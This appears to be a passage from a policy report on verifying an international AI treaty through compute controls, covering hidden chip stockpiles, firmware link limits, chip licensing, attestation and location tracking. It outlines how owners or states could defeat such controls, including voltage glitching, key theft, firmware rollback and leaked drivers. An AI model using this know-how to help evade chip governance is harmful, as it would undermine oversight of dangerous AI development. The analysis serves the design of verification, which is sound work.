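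The tolerable number of old chips still in use is even smaller if a treaty also has to control inference, because running a dangerous model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that one method of checking inference would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all relevant clusters.

### What 100,000 chips can do

Suppose that a violator has hidden 100,000 H100s, half a percent of the stock at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so training reaches only a fraction of this speed. Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an illustration. The calculation is then as follows:

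1. Each chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or 4 × 10¹⁴, useful operations per second.
2. The 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹.
3. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

This would be a large run compared with those of most published models. Scher and colleagues list about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that came close to the best American models. The hidden cluster could do 25 times as many operations in a month.

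The run could take less than 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100, and 50% utilisation. Under those assumptions, the same run takes 12 days. The table applies both sets of assumptions to the example above and to the four training limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

| Training operations | Where the figure comes from | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
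|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in Scher and colleagues' draft | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Limit in one other proposal | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | The example above | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | Limit in two proposals | 9.5 months | 4 months |

A cluster this size could exceed even the most permissive limit within a year. If the world's stock of AI chips grew to 218 million H100-equivalents, the cluster's share would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%, but the training run would still take 29 days.

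The chips can be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, linked by training methods that need little communication. They think a state determined to violate a treaty could easily afford this arrangement, even if it raised the cost of training by 30%. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site.

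Collecting 100,000 chips unnoticed would be hard for a company, but less so for a government. Epoch AI's central estimate is that enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 for six clusters of that size, although many different buyers may hold them.

### Better algorithms make old chips more useful

The example also assumes that training methods stay the same, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Both MIRI studies use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. Barnett, writing in August 2026, cites a range from three to 60 times a year.

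At the low end of that range, a model that takes 29 days to train on 100,000 H100s today could be trained in the same time on about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. At the high end, 1,700 would be enough after one year. The range is too wide for precise planning, and sixtyfold progress may not continue for long. But even at the low end, the number of chips that could stay hidden without undermining a treaty falls by two thirds every year.

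Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, cut the necessary operations 7.2-fold. That equals about two years of average progress. If a treaty body lowered its limits on a fixed schedule, such a jump could suddenly leave them too high.

Waiting for old chips to wear out doesn't reduce the risk at current rates of progress. If each year a fraction r of the chips stays in use and each operation becomes a times as useful, the old stock's usefulness changes by a factor of r × a. With r at 0.85 and a at 3, it grows about 2.5-fold a year, even though 15% of the chips leave use. Two thirds of the old chips would have to leave use every year to keep the stock's usefulness constant.

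A treaty could also try to slow progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI models more capable, and Barnett expects governments to need some restrictions of this kind if they want to hold back AI for more than a few months. Such rules would be hard to verify, because research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre. They would also have to cover AI systems that do research themselves. If the rules failed, a treaty that relied on old chips wearing out would face a growing threat from the remaining chips, even as their number fell.

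## Judging whether a firmware update could limit the links of old chips

Old chips stay useful for as long as they work, so a treaty that must take effect before they wear out has to restrict them where they are. The simplest way would be a firmware update, which a manufacturer can send to every owner without anyone opening a server. The closest detailed design instead switches a chip off unless a regulator has licensed it, but much of that design would also work for a link limit. However, the easiest links to restrict are the direct ones between neighbouring chips, and large clusters also depend on connections through the host computer and the data-centre network.

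### What firmware controls

An accelerator runs its firmware on small control processors beside the units that do the arithmetic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites a report that each Nvidia chip has 10 to 40 of these processors. One of them can access everything in the chip, including its memory.

Firmware also sets up the chip's connections. The H100 has a "confidential mode" that protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. According to Nvidia, when a chip starts in this mode, the firmware puts up a barrier against unauthorised access before it switches on the PCIe connection to the host. So firmware already has some control over what passes through that connection.

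Owners can't write such firmware themselves. Nvidia's chips check for the company's cryptographic signature at startup and run only firmware that carries it, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). This check, called secure boot, would stop an owner from editing out a link limit, but it also means that a treaty needs the manufacturer's help. Other governments would have to trust what the manufacturer wrote, because outside auditors can't easily confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

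### Petrie's design for licensing chips

CNAS and Kulp's team at RAND both proposed "Offline Licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a firmware update could deliver. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a chip's operation. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days at the A100's top speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second (Nvidia, 2022).

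The chip handles licences as follows:

1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, bears the regulator's signature and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for the next licence.

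Limiting old chips' links through a firmware update that checks for licences requires three hardware features. Firmware verification keeps the owner from loading altered firmware. Rollback protection keeps the owner from going back to an older version, which would have a valid signature but no licence check. Secure non-volatile memory holds a record of used licences that is kept without power and that the owner can't rewrite.

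Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists the first two features. Petrie infers the third, secure memory, because rollback protection needs a safe place to store the lowest permitted version number. It isn't clear how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each eight-day licence used up one bit, a hundred bits would last a little over two years, so Petrie suggests giving each licence a larger allowance. A chip without such memory could instead ask the regulator for approval every time it starts.

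Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that chips with the three features could have the system within a year. These are rough estimates from outside the chip companies. One reason for the optimism is that a licence check works the same way whatever the chip is running. Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining were probably harder to build, because the chip had to detect what kind of work it was doing.

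An update does nothing until the owner installs it. Petrie suggests that governments could require installation by law, or make it a condition for buying more chips or keeping a warranty. These measures might persuade a cloud company, but not a government that is hiding chips, so firmware can restrict only declared chips.

### From a licence to a link limit

An update that limits links would have to identify the chip, store a list of approved partners, check each link at start-up, slow or block unapproved links, and resist removal. Petrie's design covers some of these steps much better than others.

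Newer chips already have most of what they need to identify themselves. A licence only requires a chip to compare a number in a file with its own, but a link limit requires it to prove its identity to another chip, which takes a secret key. Nvidia burns such a key into tiny fuses on every H100. The H100 currently uses the key to prove its identity to software on the host, so chips would need a new routine for checking one another.

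The list of partners is too big for the protected memory. An H100-type public key takes up about 96 bytes, so a list for a pod of 256 chips needs about 25 kilobytes. But the list could be kept in ordinary storage if the regulator signed it. The protected memory would then hold only the list's version number, to stop an owner from restoring an old list, much as Petrie's design stops an owner from reusing a licence.

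Version numbers could even run out if each new list used up one bit. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one a week for every 256 chips. If each interruption required a replacement chip, and so a new list, a hundred bits would last a group of 256 chips about two years. Many interruptions don't involve a broken chip, so the bits would last longer than that, but a treaty body would still have to ration changes to the lists.

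Petrie's design does not include a check of the links. In Nvidia's eight-chip and 72-chip systems, the direct links run through switches, so the chips would have to pass their signatures through a switch. A check at start-up also shows only which chips were connected at that moment. The H100 sends data over NVLink unencrypted, so in principle someone could let approved chips complete the check and then tap or redirect the traffic. Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink traffic in groups of up to eight, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe.

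For chips without the necessary encryption circuits, O'Gara and colleagues suggest repeating the identity check at random intervals, which would probably be less secure. The H100's main arithmetic units could instead do the encryption. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, so encrypting 900 GB/s of traffic would use about 3% of the chip's computing power. The 3% figure is optimistic because it assumes the chip's peak speed for matrix multiplication, which is a different kind of work from encryption.

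The next step is to slow the link traffic to a set rate, which Petrie's design can't do because it can only stop the whole chip. The H100 already counts the data that crosses its NVLink and PCIe connections. Firmware could perhaps use that count the way Petrie's design uses its meter, with an allowance in bytes instead of clock cycles. Of three possible ways to meter a chip, Ansari considers repurposed counters the weakest against a determined opponent, because Nvidia built them for debugging, not to resist tampering.

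Petrie's protection against removing the update would apply almost unchanged to a limit on links. To prevent rollback, the chip burns fuses that record the lowest firmware version it will accept, and nobody can restore a burned fuse. However, in the automotive chips covered by Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, the device burns a fuse only if its voltage and temperature are suitable. Otherwise it starts normally and tries again next time. Under a scheme like this, an owner could install the new firmware while the chip still accepts the old version. A treaty body would need proof that the fuses had been burned as well as proof that the update was running.

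Nvidia has already released a firmware update that it treats as one-way. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that Nvidia doesn't support downgrading from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier on H100-generation servers that use the confidential computing features.

Physical attacks are harder to stop. An attacker can disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that it accepts altered firmware. Some chips have defences against this, but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that Nvidia's confidential mode addresses. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these security features usually aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

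Nvidia designed confidential mode to protect a customer who chooses to use it, and the server's operator can turn it off with a command. Under a treaty, the operator is also the possible attacker, so the operator must not be able to turn off a link limit. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles might stop a company, but a state could afford the equipment and spend longer on the attacks.

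### The path through the host

Even a perfect limit on NVLink would leave most clusters connected. The clearest example is the A100 sold as a plug-in card, which NVLink connects to only one other card. All other traffic uses PCIe, at about a tenth of the speed. In a cluster of 10,000 of these cards, an update that shut down NVLink would cut the NVLink connections between 5,000 pairs, but all 10,000 cards could remain in the cluster.

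Larger systems have the same gap, because traffic to other servers and racks leaves through network adapters. In Nvidia's GB200 racks, for example, every two Blackwell chips share a host processor and two network adapters. These adapters are separate devices with their own firmware, which an update to the accelerator doesn't change. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several adapter models that can each prove their identity.

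The accelerator's firmware would therefore have to limit its PCIe connection too. But the chip also uses that connection to receive training data and models and to send results. An H100 can receive about 64 GB/s over PCIe, enough to fill its 80 GB of memory in just over a second. In an early release of confidential mode, encryption on the host processor cut the speed to about 4 GB/s, so filling the memory would take about 20 seconds. Nvidia reports that jobs with a lot of computing per byte of input still ran at close to normal speed.

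A treaty limit would be far tighter. Under the BIS example of 1 GB/s shared by 256 chips, each chip would get a thousandth of the bandwidth it had in that early release, and filling its memory would take more than five hours. Limiting only outgoing data would avoid most of this delay, but saving a large model would still be slow.

A more serious problem is that the chip can't easily determine where its outgoing data will end up. A saved model going to a local disk, gradients going to another server in the same pod, and gradients going to a forbidden pod all leave through the same PCIe connection, so a simple limit would slow all three.

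As a result, the pod would shrink to the chips that NVLink joins directly. For many H100 servers, that means eight chips with a total of 640 GB of memory, too little to hold Llama 3.1 405B, which needs 810 GB. Owners would struggle to run some large models, although a link limit is not meant to restrict inference. The limit would also have to fall in proportion to the size of the pod, so an allowance of 1 GB/s for 256 chips would become 31 MB/s for eight.

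Encrypting outgoing data, as proposed for new chips, could also solve the routing problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which each device requests permission from an outside authority to contact certain partners and receives their public keys. A chip could then send those partners encrypted data at full speed by any route and slow down all other traffic.

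However, that scheme relies on a dedicated security processor that handles everything entering and leaving the accelerator. Old chips don't have one, so firmware on their existing processors would have to do its job. O'Gara and colleagues say it is still an open research question whether anyone can securely adjust link limits after manufacture.

The update could instead target the network adapter, which sits directly on the path between servers and often has programmable processors. But an owner can swap the adapter for another maker's model, as Amazon does in its version of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A limit in network equipment therefore needs physical safeguards as well as firmware.

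### What the A800 and H800 show

While American export controls still took interconnect bandwidth into account, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower direct links. A manufacturer can therefore lower the link speed of an existing product before selling it.

A moderate reduction in link bandwidth achieves little. The H800 has about half the NVLink bandwidth of the H100, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days. Its engineers had the chips compute while data was in transit, which hides much of the delay. A treaty would need a limit thousands of times lower, and it would have to cover the network as well as NVLink.

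The A800 and H800 are a precedent only for slowing the links. A Fixed Set link limit also has to distinguish approved partners from others, which requires identity checks that a uniform reduction in speed doesn't need.

Whether an update could slow old chips in the same way depends on how Nvidia set the lower speed, which the speed alone doesn't reveal. If Nvidia permanently disabled part of the connection during manufacture, for instance by burning fuses, the limit would be hard to undo, but a treaty could apply it to chips already sold only if firmware can still burn those fuses. If Nvidia used signed firmware, an update might slow an ordinary A100 or H100, but another signed version might restore the speed. A drafter would need Nvidia's engineers to say which method they used before citing these chips as evidence that a retrofit is possible.

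### Licences instead of link limits

Petrie's original design avoids the routing problem, because a chip without a licence does no work on any network. A treaty body could renew licences only for owners who show that they keep their chips in clusters of the permitted size. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a similar condition, under which owners must show that they have followed the rules before their licences are renewed. The firmware would then only have to enforce the licence, and inspectors would check the cluster.

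Requiring a licence for a chip to run looks more achievable than limiting its links in firmware, but it gives the treaty body much more power. Whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's data centres by withholding licences. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote shutdown and calls it political rather than technical. Petrie suggests that several regulators, or two thirds of an approved group, could sign each licence. Governments would still depend on the manufacturer, because only the manufacturer signs the firmware. A milder variant, which Ansari attributes to the RAND team, would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance instead of stopping it.

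A state that plans to leave the treaty could also save up licences first. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. With eight-day licences and no stockpile, chips would stop within about a week of the last delivery, unless the state could break the firmware.

### Which chips have the necessary features

Nvidia's recent chips come closest to meeting the requirements. According to the January 2026 estimates, Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of the computing capacity sold by the five largest makers, mostly in H100, H200 and Blackwell chips. The table compares the features that matter most for a link limit.

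| Nvidia family | Blocks altered and older firmware | Can prove which firmware it runs | Can encrypt NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB plug-in card) | Yes | Only with an extra security chip | No |
| H100 and H200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes, in groups of up to eight |

The A100 needs the most care because cards of the same model differ. Nvidia told customers in *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* that a severe shortage had led it to sell some cards without the extra security chip. Those cards still block altered and older firmware, so they could probably run a licence check, but they can't prove to an outsider which firmware they are running. An inspector can tell the two versions apart by the part number on the back.

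The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, and Nvidia supports its multi-chip protected mode on eight-chip servers with either chip. Petrie's doubt about spare protected memory also applies to the H200. Blackwell's NVLink encryption would make identity checks more reliable, but Nvidia sells many Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks, which are much larger than groups of eight.

The other manufacturers would have to confirm whether each accelerator they sell has the three features. CNAS lists AMD among the companies whose chips have many of the necessary features, but that description covers AMD's products broadly, and a treaty would need details for each Instinct model. CNAS also reports that Google uses security features on its chips to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips. If TPUs have the same features, they would be fairly easy to identify. TPUs also connect directly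 to their neighbours in a grid, so a limit on direct links would divide a TPU cluster more than an Nvidia one. The grid also makes it difficult to route traffic around a chip that firmware has cut off.

Amazon's servers use the company's own network cards as a security barrier, which might help enforce a limit around its Trainium chips. But that barrier protects Amazon's systems from its customers, and a treaty would have to restrict Amazon itself.

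Secure boot is a poor safeguard when the chip's owner also signs its firmware. A cloud company that uses Nvidia chips can't remove a limit without Nvidia's signature or a successful attack. Google and Amazon design and run their own accelerators, so either could sign a version without the limit if it controls the signing key. Huawei's Ascend chips raise a similar problem between states, because other governments would have to trust updates from a company that Beijing could pressure. China would have the same concern about Washington's influence over Nvidia. For these chips, a treaty would need to require that an outside body also sign the firmware, and the chips would have to be able to reject firmware without that second signature.

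## Proving to another state that the update is installed and stays installed

Suppose Nvidia has written a firmware update that limits the links of old chips, and a government declares that every chip on its territory has it. Other governments will want proof. An inspector would have to find out:

- whether every chip received the update
- whether each chip is running it now
- whether the owner can undo it
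- who could issue a different version.

Recent chips can provide good evidence of which firmware they are running. The other questions are harder, starting with how to deal with chips whose owners never install the update.

### Owners who refuse the update

Scher and colleagues would use firmware updates to track where chips are, but they note that owners could choose not to update. They suggest bundling the tracking with security and performance patches from the first day of their agreement, so that any chip that receives a patch would also have to report its location.

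Withholding patches would put pressure on a cloud company, because its customers expect secure servers. It would have little effect on a hidden cluster, which can run offline with the software it already has. Scher and colleagues rate firmware tracking as only somewhat useful, and only for clusters of roughly 16 to 100 H100s. For larger clusters, they rely on other methods, such as inspections and sales records.

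Expiring licences help only after the update has been installed. Under Petrie's scheme, a chip stops when its allowance runs out, but only the updated firmware checks for a licence, so a chip that never received the update keeps working without one. Once the update is installed, the owner needs a new licence at regular intervals, and the treaty body can demand fresh evidence about the firmware each time. If the owner stops cooperating, the chips eventually stop working, even if no inspector has noticed anything.

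The first installation therefore needs inspectors on site, who can record each chip's identity and confirm that it no longer accepts older firmware. The treaty also needs a rule for chips that fail this check. Under a general rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, the owner must switch off any AI hardware whose activity the treaty body cannot verify, and inspectors must keep confirming that it is off. The same rule could cover chips for which nobody has written an update.

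### From the factory key to a signed report

To show which firmware it is running, a chip can produce a signed report about itself, a process called attestation. On a chip like the H100, it works roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the firmware.
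3. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip puts the random number and the fingerprint into a report and signs it with the secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature and the random number, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware.

The random number stops an operator from saving a good report and presenting it again after changing the firmware.

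The report should also give the lowest firmware version the chip still accepts, to rule out a return to older firmware. Petrie was not sure whether existing reports include this number, but hoped manufacturers could add it.

A chip that rejects older firmware can still become vulnerable. Suppose version 5 adds the link limit, version 6 has a flaw that lets owners switch the limit off, and version 7 fixes the flaw. An owner still on version 5 can install version 6, because it is newer and has a valid signature, and then switch the limit off. This remains possible until the chip's lowest permitted version moves up to 7. After every serious flaw, the treaty body would have to get all owners to update again and collect new reports.

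A valid report identifies the chip, but it doesn't show which building the chip is in or describe the cables and switches that connect it to others. Most importantly, it provides no information about chips that never report. At the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, attestation could have confirmed the processors that Nvidia found, but it couldn't have shown what happened to the 50,000 that Nvidia didn't find.

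Reports from old chips mainly describe the chips' present state. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, explain that the separate processor in a FlexHEG could also make verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour. Without such a processor, an inspector has to keep requesting new reports, but this doesn't require an internet connection. Petrie suggests that owners of isolated chips could apply for licences by email, and an inspector could similarly carry random numbers into a closed site and bring signed reports out.

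### When the owner can open the chip

Attestation works only while the secret key stays secret and the chip's start-up checks stay intact. Whether they do depends on how hard the owner tries to break them. CNAS distinguishes three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues quote its definitions. The table adds an example of each under a treaty that limits links.

| Setting | How the attacker behaves | Example |
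|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very anxious to avoid discovery | A cloud company that wants a larger cluster |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends a lot but still wants to avoid being caught | A state that stays in the treaty and cheats |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and doesn't mind discovery | A state that has left the treaty |

A firmware limit with attestation could work reasonably well in the minimally adversarial setting. To evade it, a company would have to attack its own hardware, probably break the law and rely on its employees to keep quiet.

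A state that cheats in secret is much harder to guard against. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware security problems of checks inside the chip as "severe, unsolved". It finds that security features have a mixed record at best and that most AI chips appear to have been designed without important precautions, such as testing by leading outside experts. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could sign a report describing firmware that the chip isn't running, and the signature would look genuine.

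A flaw in the permanent part of the start-up process would be worse, because no update could repair it and every chip of the same design would have it. For the H100 and H200, such a flaw could affect 4.3 million chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that flawed security features could force owners to replace millions of chips.

A treaty may not need perfect chips, however, because a state that cheats in secret has something to lose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a rule from cryptography. Cheating doesn't pay when

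probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a state would lose five times as much by being caught as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. Both the loss and the gain are hard to estimate. A government that expects advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage may put the gain very high.

Ansari makes a similar argument from nuclear inspections, where the aim is for any interference to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. For chips, they might find it by examining a cross-section of a chip or by noticing a discrepancy in the register. Ansari also considers it economically implausible that even very capable attackers would alter or probe thousands of chips one by one.

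The labor needed to alter chips one at a time seems unlikely to deter a state. If one technician needed a day per chip, altering 100,000 chips would take about 400 person-years. A government could afford that for hardware worth $2 billion to $4 billion. Keeping the work secret would be harder, since hundreds of people would know about it.

Random sampling would add to the risk. If a fraction f of the chips at a site are altered and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is about

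1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the examination destroys the chips, replacing them would cost roughly $6 million to $12 million. But sampling an altered chip helps only if the laboratory recognises the alteration, and an attack that uses a firmware flaw may leave no physical trace. Such an attack would also be easy to spread, because it would work on every chip with that firmware.

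CNAS suggests firmware licences as an early, additional precaution for exported chips and regards tamper-evident devices as a promising next step. Such devices might be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but manufacturers didn't build tamper evidence into old chips, so a treaty would have to require seals or enclosures added from outside.

Firmware can at best delay a state that has left the treaty, because its engineers no longer need to hide their work and can try methods that destroy some of the chips. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, but their draft doesn't require it.

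### Trusting the company that signs

Even if a chip is untouched and runs the approved firmware, trusting it means trusting whoever can sign the next version. In Petrie's licensing design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so whoever signs the firmware can replace that key and give the regulator's role to someone else. Petrie warns that a thief who stole the manufacturer's signing key could make altered firmware look legitimate. A single employee could do the same or add a backdoor. The manufacturer also certifies the chips' keys, so it could certify a key that doesn't belong to a real chip.

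China would distrust an update signed by Nvidia, and the United States would distrust one signed by Huawei. The update might contain a hidden way to disable chips in other countries or copy their data, and the company might give customers at home a version without the limit.

When some American commentators and policymakers proposed remote controls for exported chips, Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in. A treaty's link limit would also restrict a chip after its sale, though the treaty would describe it openly, so it would not be a secret backdoor. A foreign government would still need a way to confirm that the update did nothing else.

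If Nvidia published the update's source code, both governments could read it, compile it themselves and check that the result has the same fingerprint as the firmware in the chips. Without that check, the installed code could differ unnoticed from the published code. The reviewers would also need to read code outside the update, because a chip has many control processors and any of them might have access to the links. If Nvidia refused to publish so much of its design, experts from both sides could read the code in a secure room.

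Joint signing is harder for firmware than for licences, because old chips check only for the manufacturer's signature when they start. An update could require a second signature on later versions, but Nvidia could still sign a version without that requirement, and an owner could install it directly.

Attestation would limit the damage, because the new version would have a different fingerprint. If both governments agreed on a list of approved fingerprints, they would notice the change at the next report. Attestation would only detect the change, not prevent it, and it assumes that the chip reports its fingerprint accurately.

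New chips could offer stronger assurance than those already in use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits that block essential parts of a chip unless it has recently processed a valid licence. Since the barrier is in the hardware, new firmware alone shouldn't be able to remove it. A chip could also contain several types of these circuits, in case an attacker learns to defeat one.

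Open code and joint signatures would not reveal a hidden function in the hardware. To look for one, each government could pick chips at random and have its own laboratory compare their circuits with the manufacturer's design. A few samples would be enough if the function were built into every chip, the laboratory could recognise it, and the manufacturer shared the design.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's rules for cryptographic equipment. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in today's AI chips. A prize open to researchers from both countries would be a cheap first step and could show, before a treaty takes effect, whether the chips' security is too weak to rely on.

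### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already used software to restrict what buyers can do with its chips. In February 2021, during a shortage of gaming cards, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its mining speed. The limiter relied on the chip, its firmware and the driver, the program the host computer uses to control the card.

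The following month, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Because Nvidia itself had issued the driver, they could bypass the limit this way without stealing a key or attacking the chip.

Nvidia's limiter is weak evidence that a treaty could restrict old chips, since Nvidia applied it only to new cards and said it would not slow down cards it had already sold. It is better evidence of how a restriction can fail. A link limit shouldn't depend on a driver that the owner can replace with an earlier one, and the treaty body should test each new firmware version before the manufacturer signs it. Otherwise one mistaken release could undo the limit on millions of chips, and owners who wanted to keep the faulty version would stop updating.

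### Software that checks where chips are

Location checking is a more encouraging precedent because it already works on chips in use. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

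The delay before a reply arrives limits how far away a chip can be, because an operator can make the reply arrive later but not sooner than physics allows. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signed reply comes back within 2 milliseconds, the chip that signed it is at most 200 kilometres away. Real networks add other delays, so the true distance is usually shorter. The method assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key to a different device.

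On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Its records help the Bureau of Industry and Security audit where the chips are. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg sees the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

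The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 1% of the 9.4 million Nvidia chips in the January 2026 estimates. Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites in person after delivery rather than rely on the software alone.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location checking for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move chips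 before or after one.

The bill would leave out many of the chips already in use. The quoted text applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It doesn't appear to cover a chip that stays with the same owner in a foreign data centre, or one that never leaves the United States, where most of the world's AI computing capacity is.

Congress has not yet passed the act, but it may do so soon. Supporters want to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed to include them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), and the text of the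 defence bill could appear within days. China opposes the package, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its objections in July.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the safeguards. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

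Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, but Nvidia's later actions support him. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company made its location tool compulsory for a class of customers. The committee's text also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law. The association's word "untested" is still partly fair, because Fleet Intelligence has mostly served customers who agreed to use it. Good results with those customers don't show how well it would resist a smuggler, let alone a government.

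A link limit would be harder to enforce than a location check, even on the same chips. For a location check, a chip only has to sign a short message while a computer elsewhere measures how long the reply takes. Enforcing a link limit would require the chip to identify the chips it communicates with and control its traffic the whole time it is working, including traffic that leaves through the host computer.

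Defeating a link limit can be harder to detect than removing location software. A chip without its location software stops replying, which alerts the checker, but if a chip keeps sending normal reports after its link limit is defeated, nobody outside sees the extra traffic. Occasional location checks can catch an owner moving thousands of chips to another country because the move takes days or weeks. They are less suited to link limits, since an operator could reconnect chips between two checks and then restore the approved arrangement.

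Honest owners also have more reason to accept location checks than link limits. Location checks barely affect a chip's performance and may help owners buy more chips. A link limit prevents owners from running large training jobs that they could run before, so even those with no wish to build a dangerous model would have a reason to get around it.

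## Limiting old chips with equipment outside the chip

An old chip can't join a large training cluster if its server has no fast connection to other servers, whatever firmware the chip runs. A treaty could leave the chips as they are and restrict the cables, switches and cabinets around them. Inspectors would not have to trust the chips, but they would have to make sure that no data leaves by another route and that the chips stay with the equipment.

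### Removing and slowing the connections

The cheapest measure is to divide the servers into pods and unplug every cable between them, leaving each pod one connection to the outside for customers' questions and the model's answers. Technicians would also have to block unused ports and give each pod its own storage, because pods that share disks can exchange gradients through them. The network that administrators use to restart servers is another possible route, since an ordinary gigabit link carries 125 MB/s, about ten times what Scher and Thiergart estimate a pod needs for low-communication training.

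Unplugging most of the cables achieves little if one fast cable remains. A single 400-gigabit cable carries 50 GB/s, which is 50 times the BIS example limit for a whole pod. The last connection therefore needs either a device that slows it to the limit or a port that can't exceed the limit.

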